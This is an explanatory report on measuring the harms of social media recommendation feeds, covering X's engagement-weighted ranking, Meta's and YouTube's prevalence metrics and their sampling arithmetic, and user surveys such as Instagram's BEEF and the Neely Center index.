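# Measuring the harm done by recommendation systems beyond rule-breaking content

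## How feeds are ranked and which harms a rulebook leaves out

A recommendation system is software that chooses which posts or videos each user of a platform sees, and in what order. Its output is the feed, such as the For You page on TikTok and X, the home page on YouTube, or the main scroll on Facebook and Instagram. The companies that run these feeds also publish rules about what users may post, and their safety reports mostly cover those rules. The figure they usually report is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that went to content the rules forbid.

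Much of what people object to in a feed breaks no rule, so prevalence does not count it. Researchers, regulators and the companies have tried to measure these other effects. A harm measure is any number meant to track harm from a feed, whether or not someone broke a rule. Knowing how a post gets into a feed helps in judging these measures.

### From billions of posts to a few dozen

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, describes four steps that most large systems share. The platform first removes posts that violate its rules. It then runs a fast, rough search for candidates, which are posts that this user might plausibly want. A model scores each candidate, and the scores set the order. A last pass adjusts that order, for instance to stop one topic from filling the screen. The candidate search eliminates most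 of the posts. According to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), it can reduce a pool of billions to a few hundred or a few thousand.

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the code of its For You feed, so outsiders can see how a working product ranks posts. In the May 2026 release, the candidates are recent posts by accounts the user follows and posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and posts containing muted words. A neural network then estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, repost, click on, share or linger on each remaining post, or follow its author. It also estimates the probability that the user will mark the post "not interested", report it, or mute or block its author.

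The collective name for such actions is engagement. Stray and colleagues define it as behavior in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. Engagement-based ranking means ordering posts by the predicted chance of these actions. X's version is a weighted sum:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The example below uses two posts to show how ranking works, a friend's photo of a finished vegetable garden and a jibe at the supporters of a political party. The weights come from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about a 2026 release of X's code. The probabilities are invented, and the example includes only three of the many actions.

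| Action | Weight | Garden: probability | Garden: contribution | Jibe: probability | Jibe: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.08 | 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 0.300 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0001 | −0.023 | 0.0006 | −0.140 |
| **Score** | | | **0.127** | | **0.200** |

The jibe ranks first because of its predicted replies, although this user is less than half as likely to like it and six times as likely to report it. X also adjusts scores after the sum, and one adjustment multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75. Even with that reduction, the jibe would score 0.150 and still rank first.

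The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities of liking or reporting a post, not the numbers of likes and reports it has already received. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* discusses a popular misreading of the weights, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large for a tiny probability to matter.

People at the company choose these weights, and the order of the feed depends on the choice. With a weight of 1 on replies instead of 5, the garden would score 0.087 and the jibe would fall below zero. The weights also move. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by an X user who reads each release, puts the like at 0.708 in December 2026, and traces the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72. (With the newer weight on likes, the jibe still beats the garden.)

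Every term in X's sum is about something the user does on the platform, so the formula counts harm only when it leads to one of those actions. It leaves out how the user feels an hour later and what they come to think of their neighbors. Platforms can add other kinds of terms. Moehring and colleagues list scores for a post's own properties, such as toxicity or informativeness, and predictions of how a user would answer a survey question about the post.

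### Violating, borderline and plainly allowed

Under a platform's published rules, posts fall into three classes: violating content, which the rules forbid; borderline content, which comes close to breaking a rule without doing so; and everything else, which is plainly allowed. Under a typical rule against hate speech, for example, a call to attack members of an ethnic minority breaks the rule. A series of sneering hints about them that stops short of a slur is borderline. An accurate news report of a burglary by one of them is plainly allowed, even when it is the thirtieth such report in a row.

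Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sums up its approach in *Taking action* as "remove, reduce and inform". It takes down violating posts, shows some other problematic posts to fewer people, and adds warnings or context to some that may mislead or upset. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* gives examples of borderline content, such as sexually suggestive poses, profanity, gory images and "borderline hate speech".

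Meta demotes some posts only because it considers them low in quality. These posts may be nowhere near breaking a rule, so "reduced" covers more than "borderline". In October 2023 the company replaced its general guideline on borderline posts with personalized ranking, according to its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, and it now makes them less visible for people who prefer not to see them. How much borderline content Facebook shows therefore varies from person to person by design, and a single figure for the whole platform would be a poor guide to any one feed.

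Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 2018 note that a platform could not solve the problem by forbidding more. Wherever the company draws the line, he wrote, people engage more with posts that come closer to it, even when they say afterwards that they dislike them. Moehring and colleagues, who quote the note, accept this pattern but reject Zuckerberg's description of it as natural. They say that the ranking rewards such posts, that creators learn what it rewards, and that the company could have designed it differently. Both explanations imply that under a stricter rulebook, people would be drawn to posts just inside the new line.

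### Harms that need no violation

Outrage and hostility between groups are the most familiar case. Someone posts a genuine thirty-second clip of a protester screaming at a passer-by, with the caption "This is who they are." The clip contains no slur, threat or falsehood. One side replies in anger, the other defends itself, and both come away liking each other a little less. Political scientists call dislike of the opposing political side affective polarization. Stray and colleagues distinguish polarization, in which divisions harden across society, from radicalization, in which a few people leave the mainstream and may turn to violence. Rules against threats and incitement mainly address radicalization.

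Sensationalism can exaggerate a risk or a cure and mislead readers even when no sentence is false. For example, the headline "Doctors stunned by what this fruit does to your heart" might run above an article that accurately describes a small experiment on mice. Facebook shows some of this content to fewer people, and Reuters' *Facebook explains content it demotes in news feed in bid for transparency* (2021) lists clickbait and exaggerated health claims among the demoted posts. The company had trouble defining the category. Facebook's *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines* (2021) was published in September and included a revised definition of sensational health content by December.

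The harm from social comparison can depend on both the post and who sees it. For example, a young woman posts a beach photo in which she looks fit and happy. No rule could sensibly forbid the photo, and her sister is pleased to see it, but a classmate who is unhappy with her own body feels worse. The classmate is making what psychologists call an upward comparison, measuring herself against someone who seems better off. Psychologists have proposed upward comparison as one link between social media and depression or anxiety.

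Cumulative exposure is harm from repetition. One video of a low-calorie lunch is harmless to nearly everyone, but a fifteen-year-old who lingers on it may get forty more like it that evening, such as meal plans, weigh-ins, and before-and-after pictures. Ranking one post at a time makes this harm easy to overlook. X's model scores each candidate post independently of the others, so a video's score doesn't reflect how many similar ones will appear beside it. The model uses the user's history, but to predict what they will engage with next. Only the adjustments after scoring, which thin out posts that are too alike, counteract the repetition. Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should override a user's evident wish to watch dieting videos if it can infer that the user has an eating disorder and research links such videos to bad outcomes for people with one.

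Compulsive use is another harm that a rulebook leaves out. Suppose a man opens an app at eleven at night to watch a cooking clip and keeps watching until two, as he has on most nights this month. He enjoys the clips but is too tired to work properly the next day. Moehring and colleagues class this as harmful usage, which they separate from harmful content because the damage can occur "even if no particular item is objectionable". Loss of sleep is one of their examples.

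These harms overlap. The diet feed can involve both comparison and compulsion, and an angry argument can keep someone awake just as a cooking clip can.

### Post, view, user, population

The harms a measure can detect depend on the unit it counts. The four common units are the post, the view, the user and the population. An attentive reader could spot the mouse-study headline by looking at the post, but looking at cooking clips would not reveal the man's lost sleep.

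A topic's share of posts can differ greatly from its share of views. Suppose a platform holds 50,000 posts, five of them about extreme dieting, and has 1,000 users who each see 100 posts a day. If 1,000 of those 100,000 daily views go to those five posts, extreme dieting accounts for 0.01 percent of posts but 1 percent of views. Its share of views is a hundred times as large because the ranking showed those posts so often. Researchers therefore care more about exposure, meaning what users saw, than about what others posted.

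The share of views has a limitation too, because it doesn't show how views are distributed among users. If 1,000 users each view 100 posts a day, dieting posts make up 1 percent of views whether every user sees one or ten users see nothing else and the rest see none. Telling these cases apart requires adding up views for each person. Even those totals measure only exposure, and finding out how the posts affected people requires measuring things like their mood, sleep and attitudes.

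An average can also hide a harm. If 950 of the 1,000 users score 0.1 points higher on a well-being scale and the other 50 score 1.9 points lower, the average does not change.

Some harms appear only at the level of the whole population. Newspapers may write angrier headlines to rank higher in the feed, and people who never open the app then read those headlines too. Moehring and colleagues call such harms systemic, meaning that they are widespread, arise from feedback between the recommendation system and other people or institutions, undermine important rights or institutions, and are hard to reverse. A study that compares users with non-users would miss the change in the newspapers because both groups read them.

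Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, sort 144 articles by a similar scheme, with levels for the individual, the item and the whole system. They note that researchers often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" as synonyms. In their scheme, a filter bubble occurs when one user's feed conforms to that user's preferences, while an echo chamber occurs when members of a group reinforce each other's opinions, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

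### Does the number measure the harm, and did the feed cause it?

Construct validity is how well a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Engagement is the standard cautionary example, because companies often treat it as a sign of interest when it can also reflect anger. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with a post "sometimes because we agree with it, and sometimes because we’re angry at it".

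The same complaint applies to harm measures. Hours per day is a poor measure of compulsive use if some people spend those hours running a shop's account. A count of user reports combines reports from people who were harmed with reports from people who just disagreed with a post.

Stray and colleagues set out several validity checks. Suppose a classifier, a model that labels or scores posts for some property, gives each post an outrage score. The top-scoring posts should look outraged to an ordinary reader (face validity). The score should pick up sarcasm and memes as well as capital letters (content validity), agree with other accepted measures, such as ratings by people (convergent validity), and differ from a score for simply being about politics (discriminant validity). A classifier is reliable if it gives the same post the same score every time, but that score may still be wrong.

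A measure can also be valid for some people and not for others. If older users read more slowly, the time they spend on a post will overstate how much they liked it. Goodhart's law describes how a valid measure can stop being valid. Once a company rewards its staff for improving a number, they find ways to improve it that do nothing for the underlying problem, much as teachers under pressure teach to the test.

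Even a valid measure of harm does not show that the feed caused the harm. Suppose the heaviest users of a video app sleep worst. The app may be keeping them up, but the correlation could also arise because people who cannot sleep reach for their phones, or because a new baby causes both the bad nights and the scrolling. The app's causal effect on one person is the difference between how that person sleeps with it and how they would have slept without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers randomly assign people to use the app or go without it, which makes the two groups alike on average. The difference between the groups' average outcomes then estimates the average effect.

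Measuring the harm done by a recommendation system requires specifying what it is compared with. An experiment can compare the ranked feed with an unranked one, with the same feed minus one feature, or with no app at all, and each comparison measures a different effect. Removing the whole app also removes messages from friends, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. Stray and colleagues add that it is difficult to separate the effects of recommendation systems from the effects of what users create, consume and share across several platforms.

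Researchers still use observational studies because controlled experiments are hard to run. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that a controlled study needs direct access to a platform's users and its recommendation system. Companies routinely run such experiments but let few outsiders see the results. Observational studies can cover far more people, but they leave cause uncertain.

Random assignment also has a weakness when the subjects talk to each other. If half the users get a calmer feed and therefore write calmer posts, the other half will read some of those posts. The untreated group then improves too, so the gap between the groups shrinks and the experiment understates the effect of giving everyone the calmer feed.

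## Counting views of rule-breaking content

Meta's Community Standards Enforcement Report, now published twice a year, includes prevalence, the share of views on Facebook and Instagram that went to violating content. YouTube has a close equivalent, the violative view rate. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* describes it as the primary metric for the company's responsibility work. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, produces a daily version of the metric, using an AI model to label content.

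### Sampling, labeling and dividing

Meta's *Prevalence* sets out the company's method. A view occurs when a post appears on someone's screen, or when someone clicks to enlarge a photo or video. Meta draws a sample of views, and reviewers label the content in each as violating or not. They judge the whole post, so a forbidden photo at the end of an album counts even if the viewer saw only the first one. The estimate is then:

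prevalence = views of violating content ÷ all views

Suppose reviewers label 100,000 randomly chosen views and find 50 that broke a rule. Prevalence is 0.05 percent, or 5 views in every 10,000. A different 100,000 views would give a slightly different answer, so Meta reports a range with 95 percent confidence. The standard margin of error for a share p in a sample of n views is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 0.014 percentage points, for a range of 0.036 to 0.064 percent. Meta's published ranges are often only 0.01 percentage points wide. A simple random sample would need about 770,000 labeled views to be that precise.

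Meta can label fewer views by sampling more heavily where it expects violations, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose 10 percent of views happen in Groups, where 0.41 percent of views are of rule-breaking content, and 90 percent happen in the main feed, where 0.01 percent are. Reviewers label 50,000 views from each and find about 205 violations in Groups and 5 in the feed. Dividing 210 by 100,000 would give 0.21 percent, which is far too high because half the sample came from Groups. Weighting each rate by its share of all views gives the correct figure of 0.05 percent (0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01). The margin of error is 0.010 percentage points, compared with 0.014 for a simple random sample of 100,000 views.

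Some violations are so rare that a sample contains almost none, and Meta then publishes only an upper limit on their prevalence. If reviewers found no terrorist propaganda in 7,500 random views, they could be 95 percent confident that its prevalence was below 0.04 percent, but they could not tell whether it was 0.03 percent or nearly zero.

Labeling mistakes have a large effect on measured prevalence because almost all the sampled views are harmless. If the true prevalence is 0.05 percent and reviewers wrongly flag one harmless view in 2,000, the measured figure doubles to 0.10 percent. Meta sometimes has two people review a sample and a third settle disagreements.

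The same arithmetic applies when a model does the labeling. A model can label a fresh sample every day at low cost, so staff can notice a spike without waiting for the quarterly figures. But a model that correctly labels 99.9 percent of harmless views would still add 0.1 percentage points of false alarms to the estimate, twice the true prevalence in this example. Someone has to keep comparing the model's labels with careful human labels and correcting the estimate for the difference.

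### Why views and not posts

A post that nobody sees does little harm to an audience. Facebook (2019) compares prevalence to air-quality monitoring, in which regulators measure the concentration of nitrogen dioxide. The company intentionally samples views, so a post with a million views is a million times as likely to turn up in the sample as a post with one view. YouTube similarly argues against judging a platform by how fast it removes videos, because a forbidden video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views may matter less than one that reaches thousands of people in a few hours before it is removed.

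Sampling from all views also captures the company's failures to enforce its rules. Platforms publish how many posts they removed, but that number can fall either because users broke fewer rules or because the company looked less hard for violations. Facebook lists four ways that people come to see a violating post, all of which a random sample of views can include: they see it before anyone detects or reports it, they see it while it waits for review, a reviewer wrongly leaves it up, or nobody ever flags it.

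Meta's and YouTube's estimates of rule-breaking views leave some content out. Meta samples the parts of its apps that account for more than 90 percent of views, but not private conversations. YouTube's rate excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*.

### The published figures

Meta reports a separate figure for each policy area. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20 to 0.21 percent of views on Facebook and 0.14 to 0.15 percent on Instagram in the second quarter of 2026. Adult nudity and sexual activity accounted for 0.07 to 0.08 percent of views on Facebook, down from 0.10 to 0.11 percent two quarters earlier. Meta attributes the drop to its use of large language models to close gaps in enforcement.

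YouTube publishes a single rate covering all its rules. When it introduced the metric, the rate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16 to 0.18 percent. The NZ Herald gives the rate for the same quarter of 2017 as 0.63 to 0.72 percent.

Nobody can rank the two companies by these numbers, because their rules and definitions of a view differ, and one publishes a total while the other publishes parts.

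A small percentage can also mean a very large number of views. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), which compares European risk filings with American court records, puts daily views of YouTube Shorts, the platform's short-video section, at more than 200 billion. If 0.05 percent of those were violating, that would be more than 100 million views a day. When YouTube launched its rate, it declined to publish the total, saying that a percentage puts the problem in context, the NZ Herald reported.

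### What 0.05 percent means for one user

A user who sees 300 posts a day sees 2,100 a week. At a prevalence of 0.05 percent, this user can expect 2,100 × 0.0005 = 1.05 violating views a week, though some weeks they will see none and other weeks two or three. If every view had the same small chance of being a violating one, the probability of seeing none in a week would be 0.9995^2,100, or about 35 percent, so about 65 percent of such users would see at least one.

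| Views per day | Views per week | Expected violating views per week | Users who meet at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 300 | 2,100 | 1.05 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 3.5 | 97% |

Meta reports a separate figure for each policy area, so readers have to add them together to interpret them this way. On Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, violence and nudity together made up 0.27 to 0.29 percent of views, assuming that no post counted under both. The user with 300 views a day would have about six such views a week from these two policy areas alone.

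But a personalized feed will not spread violating views evenly. If all of them went to 5 percent of users, those users would each see 21 a week and everyone else would see none. Weekly reach would fall from 65 percent to 5 percent, while prevalence would stay at 0.05 percent. A company can find the real weekly reach from per-person totals or by asking people, as Instagram did in its survey of bad experiences.

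Prevalence can also fall because people scroll more. If the same user goes from 300 views a day to 400, and the extra hundred are all harmless, violating views remain at 1.05 a week but prevalence drops by a quarter, to 0.0375 percent. An app could therefore improve its score by keeping people up later watching harmless videos.

Combs (2026), in *YouTube to change how it counts video views*, reported that YouTube would change its definition of a view on August 24, 2026, and that many creators might see their totals rise. If YouTube applies the new definition to its violative view rate, the rate will change unless rule-breaking videos account for the same share of the added views as of the old ones.

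### When the rules or the reviewers change

Prevalence depends on a platform's rules as well as on what its feed shows. YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records a slight rise in the violative view rate as a result, because videos that had been allowed now counted as violations. Loosening a rule lowers the rate.

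Meta changed its rules and its enforcement in January 2025. It relaxed its restrictions on speech about gender and sexual identity. The new guidelines let users accuse people of "mental illness" on those grounds, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta Platforms after policy rollbacks, report says* (2025). For less severe violations, the company also began to rely more on user reports before acting, and it raised the level of confidence its automated systems needed to remove a post.

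The new rules lower prevalence, while weaker enforcement raises it. Suppose that before January, 500 of every million views were of posts that broke the rules. The new rules permit the posts behind 100 of those views, which lowers the count to 400. Weaker enforcement then lets through 100 more views of posts that are still forbidden, which brings the count back to 500. Prevalence is 0.05 percent before and after, although under the old rules it would now be 0.06 percent.

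Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that prevalence had stayed largely consistent for most kinds of violation. But the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent, and that of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to about 0.09 percent. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta removed less content overall during the same period.

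Violent and graphic content rose again on Facebook in the second quarter, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes to the effort to make fewer enforcement mistakes. The table covers the quarters for which Meta's summaries include a figure.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
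| Q1 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and fewer mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new training and workflows for reviewers |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The figure roughly tripled in eighteen months, but users did not necessarily see three times as much violence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the third-quarter rise to reviewers labeling samples differently. If the new labels are more accurate, the older figures were too low. The 2026 figure may also reflect a change in measurement, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said in March that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onward. Meta's summaries do not break down the rise by cause, so readers cannot work out how much of it came from more violence in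 users' feeds.

SMEX, a digital rights group, argues that figures from before and after January 2025 are not comparable because the threshold for a violation changed. This is true for the rules Meta rewrote. SMEX also argues that prevalence understates the problem because Meta now detects fewer violations. This argument is weaker because reviewers label a random sample of views, whether or not anyone flagged the post, so poorer detection should raise prevalence.

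Campaigners responded to Meta's figures with a survey of around 7,000 active users, which the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre summarized in June 2025. Sixty-six percent said they had witnessed harmful content such as hateful or violent posts. But a single survey taken after the rule change cannot show how much exposure rose, and respondents may consider a post harmful even if it does not break Meta's rules. For a few quarters after any rule change, Meta could settle more of the dispute by labeling each sample under both the old and new rules and publishing both results.

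### Severity and context

Every violating view counts the same. A minute of a beheading video, a glimpse of an exposed breast and a gambling promotion on YouTube each add one to the numerator. Meta openly assumes that impact is proportional to the number of views. It reports policy areas separately, so a reader can at least tell violence from nudity, but within an area the mix of content can get worse without changing the measured rate.

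Some violations are also hard for a stranger to recognize. If several classmates comment "love the shoes" under a girl's photo, a reviewer sees compliments, but the girl knows they are mocking her for being poor. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that its figure covers only violations that reviewers can identify without a deeper understanding of context. The published rate therefore leaves out much of what a victim would call bullying, even when the rules forbid it.

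### Just inside the line

The numerator excludes allowed content, however much of it a feed shows. In the 2018 note, Mark Zuckerberg claimed that posts get more engagement the closer they come to breaking a rule, which suggests why this exclusion matters. He proposed reversing the incentive by showing posts to fewer people as they got closer to breaking a rule. The note attributed the pattern to Facebook's research but did not publish the data.

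If Zuckerberg was right, engagement-based ranking will tend to fill feeds with posts that prevalence doesn't count. Suppose that of every million views, 500 go to violating posts and 20,000 to posts just within the rules. If the company changes its ranking to get more comments and the 20,000 become 40,000, prevalence is still 0.05 percent. Prevalence can also fall while the feed hardly changes, for example when a creator removes the one forbidden word from a video that was taken down and uploads it again.

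In *Hate Speech Still Pays on YouTube. Regulators Should Follow the Money*, Woods (2026) argues that recommendation systems tend to reward content that comes close to breaking the rules, and that sharing ad revenue gives YouTube a financial stake in that content. Woods cites an estimate by the Global Disinformation Index, a research group, that 100 channels publishing hate speech would earn about $13.3 million from ads in 2026, of which YouTube would keep $6 million. The group applied its own definition of hate speech. Views of those channels raise the violative view rate only when YouTube's reviewers find that a video broke YouTube's rules.

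YouTube's staff have also worried about harms that its rules don't cover. A 2024 strategy document that Chapman and Steinberg found in court records named low-quality recommendations that "normalize unhealthy beliefs or behaviors" among the biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing. Such videos can comply with YouTube's rules, even when teenagers watch them past midnight. Chapman and Steinberg credit YouTube for including the violative view rate in its European risk assessment, but criticize it for leaving out measures of wellbeing and other outcomes. Better tools for finding violations would not fill this gap by themselves, since Meta's tools have missed sensitive posts that its rules allow.

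### The case for counting violations

Prevalence has advantages over vaguer measures. Anyone can read the rules and the formula and dispute either, and outsiders have checked the work. The accounting firm EY examined Meta's metrics for the last quarter of 2021 and found them fairly stated by the criteria Meta had specified, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). That kind of audit tests whether a company followed its own method. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an earlier advisory group with a wider brief, whose questions included whether the published metrics were the most informative available.

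Companies that disclose their method do not always disclose the results. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, samples public posts to estimate the same kind of rate. Its European risk assessment refers to measurements of self-harm content in 2023 and 2025, but Chapman and Steinberg found the figures blacked out.

Repeating the same calculation each quarter also lets people follow a trend. YouTube's rate fell by more than 70 percent between late 2017 and late 2020. The company says new rules tend to raise the rate, which makes it harder to attribute so large a fall to rule changes. Small changes are less reliable. Facebook warned from the start, in *Understanding the Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2018), that historical comparisons might be imperfect as the calculations changed. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* shows that the company later raised its 2020 third-quarter figure for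 violent content on Facebook from 0.05–0.06 percent to about 0.07 percent, a revision as large as some of the quarterly changes that make headlines.

The remaining argument for counting only violations is that it protects lawful speech. If regulators judged a platform by the amount of outrage in its feed, the company would have a reason to bury angry posts about a police shooting or a corrupt mayor. Meta estimates that around 91 percent of its removals on Facebook are correct, so about one in eleven is a mistake even with written rules. A category as loose as outrage would probably produce more mistakes. Counting only violations ties the company's target to rules that users can read.

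A company can measure hostility without removing hostile posts, and publishing the measurement doesn't oblige it to reduce hostility to zero. Meta already reduces the reach of some lawful posts that its rules allow, even without a public measure of outrage.

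## Surveys of what users experienced

In an experience survey, researchers ask a sample of users whether they had a given kind of bad experience in a recent period. Prevalence depends on reviewers applying a company's rules, whereas a survey counts any such experience a user reports, even if nobody broke a rule. Surveys can therefore pick up harms that no reviewer could see by looking at a post, such as lost sleep or feeling worse about one's body, but the results depend on what people remember and what bothers them.

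### Turning answers into a rate

Instagram's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey ran from June 27 to July 8, 2021, and had 237,923 respondents. Instagram (2024), an internal slide deck that became public as a court exhibit, contains the questions and many of the results.

The company's researchers listed 22 issues that users had raised through its feedback channels. Each respondent got questions about five of them, chosen at random. One question was whether they had ever felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, which the researchers called negative social comparison. Respondents could say that this had happened in the past seven days, that it had happened longer ago, or that it had never happened. The rate for an issue is then:

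weekly rate = people who said it happened in the past seven days ÷ people who got the question

Each question went to about 54,000 people on average (237,923 × 5 ÷ 22). If a fifth of them said yes, the standard margin of error would be about 0.3 percentage points. Sampling error is therefore small for the survey as a whole, and most of the doubt about BEEF is about who answered and what they meant by their answers.

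People who reported at least one issue then got follow-up questions about one of them, again picked at random. They said how often it had happened that week, where in the app it happened, what emotions they felt and for how long, and what they did about it. Instagram converted the frequency answers into numbers, so "2–3" became 2.5 and "10+" became 10, and multiplied the average by the issue's rate. An issue that 10 percent of users experience six times a week therefore scores 0.6, while one that 20 percent experience twice scores 0.4. Seeing too many political posts ranked 12th of the 22 issues by rate but 7th by this score. The score reflects some of the repetition that a yes-or-no question misses, but it counts someone who saw fifty upsetting posts as having seen ten.

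The question about location matters for judging a recommendation system because some of what BEEF measured did not happen in a feed. People who had received unwanted sexual advances said this happened in private messages 68.6 percent of the time. People who had seen someone self-harm or threaten to do so named the main feed or Stories, Instagram's short-lived posts, 31.9 percent of the time. Instagram's researchers warned against ranking parts of the app by these figures, since people spend more time in some parts than in others.

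### What the 51.6 percent counts

Overall, 51.6 percent of respondents said that in the past week they had encountered at least one of the five issues they were asked about. Arturo Bejar, a former Facebook engineering director who was then a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, cited the figure in an October 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, describing it as the share of users who had "a bad or harmful experience". The email is among the *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* from Senator Blumenthal's office.

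The survey's 22 issues include too many ads, app crashes, trouble uploading a photo, and feeling that too few people see one's posts. A user whose app froze once counts the same as a user who received threats, so the overall figure is not a rate of harm.

The total also depends on how many issues the survey asks about. If each issue had a 13.5 percent chance of affecting a given user in a given week, independently of the others, a survey about one issue would find that 13.5 percent of users had met a problem. Asking about five would give 51.6 percent, and asking about all 22 would give 96 percent, with no change in the app. Real problems tend to cluster in the same people, so the true figure for 22 issues would be lower than 96 percent, but still well above 51.6 percent.

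Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4 percent of girls and 14.6 percent of boys reported negative comparison in the past week. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to say someone had bullied them (14.4 percent compared with 8.6 percent). Older people generally reported fewer problems. For example, 31.1 percent of those aged 22 to 26 reported seeing someone bully another user, compared with 10.6 percent of those aged 45 and over.

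Bejar's email gave much higher figures for young teenagers because the first tables by age used the wrong denominator. According to Bejar's notes on the documents, these tables divided by the number of teenagers who had reported at least one problem instead of the number surveyed. Since 54.1 percent of 13- to 15-year-olds had reported a problem, multiplying the early figures for that group by 0.541 roughly corrects them.

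| Experience in the past week, ages 13 to 15 | Figure in the email | Multiplied by 0.541 | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt worse because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21.3% | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | 13.2% | 13% |
| Was a target of bullying | 21.8% | 11.8% | 8.6% of girls, 14.4% of boys |

The correction nearly halves the figures. It still leaves about one young teenager in eight reporting unwanted sexual advances within a single week.

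### Comparing users with a holdout group

Instagram also gave the survey to a holdout group, a random set of users who had not received the changes its community teams made in the first half of 2021. Comparing the holdout group's answers with those of ordinary users can show whether the changes helped, which a one-time survey of ordinary users alone can't do.

People using the updated app were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, and more likely to be concerned about their data. When two groups are compared on twenty issues, about one difference will look significant by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold, so Instagram's researchers repeated the tests with a stricter threshold and got the same results.

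The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of one percentage point between the groups. A change that spared one user in 500 a bad week would probably have gone undetected, though on an app with a billion users it would help two million people. The comparison covers only half a year of product changes, and it doesn't measure the effect of ranking because both groups had a ranked feed.

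### An older survey that stayed closer to the rules

Meta already had the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS) when Instagram developed BEEF. Instagram's researchers described TRIPS as focused on experiences that violate policy, and they wanted a survey that also covered other causes of bad experiences. BEEF reused some TRIPS questions about matters the rules cover and added questions about things like political posts, ads and a lack of control over the feed.

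The problems TRIPS measured did not match Meta's rules exactly. Meta's internal page about TRIPS, also among the documents from Senator Blumenthal's office, lists clickbait and political affective polarization as problems the survey covered. Affective polarization is dislike of the other party, which Meta's rules do not forbid. On subjects that the rules do address, such as nudity, respondents applied their own definitions, and nobody checked their answers against the rules. A TRIPS rate for nudity could therefore rise while the prevalence of forbidden nudity fell.

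TRIPS measured "perceived reach", the share of respondents who had seen or experienced a problem in the past seven days, separately from "reputational reach", the share who had heard about it from friends or the news. Without this distinction, a week of headlines about drug dealers on Instagram could look like an increase in drug dealers there. Meta also measured intensity, using a question it asked only people who had encountered the problem themselves.

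### The Neely index and Twitter's 99 percent

A company can survey its own users in detail, but it can't easily ask the same questions about its rivals. The Neely Center's *Social Media Index* (2023), from the University of Southern California, covers competing services by surveying a nationally representative panel of 1,965 American adults about each service they use. Panelists report whether, in the past 28 days, something affected them negatively and whether they saw content they would consider "bad for the world". They also report whether they learned something useful and whether they had a meaningful connection with others.

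Journalists cited the index in 2023 to suggest that advertisers should be wary of Twitter, now X. Twitter replied that more than 99 percent of the content people saw there was "healthy". In *How User Experience Metrics complement "Content that Requires Enforcement"*, the Neely team responded with a guess that "healthy" meant content that did not break Twitter's rules. Over four weeks, 23 percent of Twitter users had seen posts that they thought could increase hate, fear or anger between groups, and 17 percent had seen posts that they thought could increase the risk of violence.

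Both sides could be right, because Twitter counted content while the Neely Center counted people, and a small share of views can be spread across a large share of users. They also used different definitions. Respondents' examples of content that was bad for the world included "constant arguing between people", comments on people's appearance, and a video of a fight at a trans rights rally. Twitter's rules allow most such posts, and the Neely team said it would not want companies to remove them.

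The examples also show people objecting to opposite things. One respondent complained about transphobia, and another about the fuss over a beer company's link with gay pride. Two feeds could have the same rate even if one annoyed everyone a little and the other showed each side the posts it hates most. A higher rate on Twitter also doesn't by itself show that its ranking is to blame, because Twitter may attract people who like to argue about politics.

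Motyl's *Social Media Experiences Across Nearly 2 Years* reports the index's results up to January 2025. X still had the highest share of users who had seen something bad for the world, at 33 percent, followed by Facebook at 25 percent. No platform's rate had changed significantly since the first survey in spring 2023. The share of X users who had learned something, a benefit that a harm rate doesn't measure, had risen by 9.1 percentage points, perhaps because the last round of the survey took place around the 2024 election.

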